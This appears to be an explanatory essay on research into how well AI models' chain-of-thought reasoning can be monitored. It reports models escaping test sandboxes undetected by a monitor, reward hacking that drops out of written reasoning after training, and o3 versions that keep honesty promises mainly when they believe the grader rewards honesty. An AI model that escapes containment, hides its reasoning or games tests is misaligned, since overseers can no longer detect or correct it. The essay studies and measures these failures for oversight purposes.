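Developers rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to find out whether it intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising but fragile safeguard and asked developers to consider how their decisions might weaken it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary progress in AI is weakening the safeguard.

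The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before developers release them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to ifeng Technology's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning cannot reveal how a model solved such a problem.

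AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are meant to limit what a program can do. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

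In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) linked part of this trend to basic improvements in language models. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes in model design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also give a model more control over what its reasoning reveals. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

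draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and wants all leading developers to publish their own figures. This is much like what Ren and colleagues recommended for safety tests, and here more capability goes with less oversight.

A developer can also make misbehaviour harder to see by training on the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a Google safety document about a small experimental run of this kind. Signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, rose by 26% during training. But words about hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

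Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and mentioned 89 of those hacks, and by the end hacked 126 times and mentioned 80. A monitor that recognised every mentioned hack would show a 10% drop in hacking, although hacking had risen by 26% and unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

Behaviour in safety tests can be misleading too. When a test rewards good behaviour, a model that only seeks a high score will behave as well as one that tries to do what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained copies of a model on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader, the program that scores its work, rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could finish only by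 breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version changed its behaviour by 16 points and the late one by 78, so further training had made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done well on an honesty test that it recognised as one. Højmark and colleagues used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The results show how a high safety score can come from the wrong motive, though they don't show that the o3 OpenAI released behaves this way.

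Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is not yet known whether it works as well on the largest commercial models, and the extra training would be a new safety cost.

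OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits on capability and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own record of pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. If companies adopted such limits, weak monitoring would delay their next model, so they would have a commercial reason to improve their monitoring.

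### What to report about a safety method

A developer can avoid most of these mistakes by reporting three results for any new safety method:

- *Safety at equal capability.* If other models of similar ability average 80 on a safety test and the new one scores 84, the method may deserve credit for 4 points. Comparing it with an older, weaker model that scored 60 would suggest 24.
- *Capability at equal cost.* The developer should compare the model with one that used the same money, staff and computing power for the best available capability work, and include wrongful refusals in the comparison.
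- *Total expected harm.* The estimate should cover the extra use and the riskier tasks that the method makes possible, and show separately how much of the harm falls on outsiders.

Total harm also depends on incidents that monitors miss:

actual incidents = recorded incidents / share that monitors catch

If monitors catch 90% of incidents and record 90, about 100 occurred. If a later model is harder to monitor, so that they catch only 50% and record 75, about 150 occurred. Recorded incidents would fall by 17% while actual incidents rose by 50%. Developers can estimate the share that monitors catch by planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many they find, although a model that detects the test may behave differently in real use. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no incidents to count, so a developer can only publish the range of probabilities it assumed and the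 evidence that would change them.
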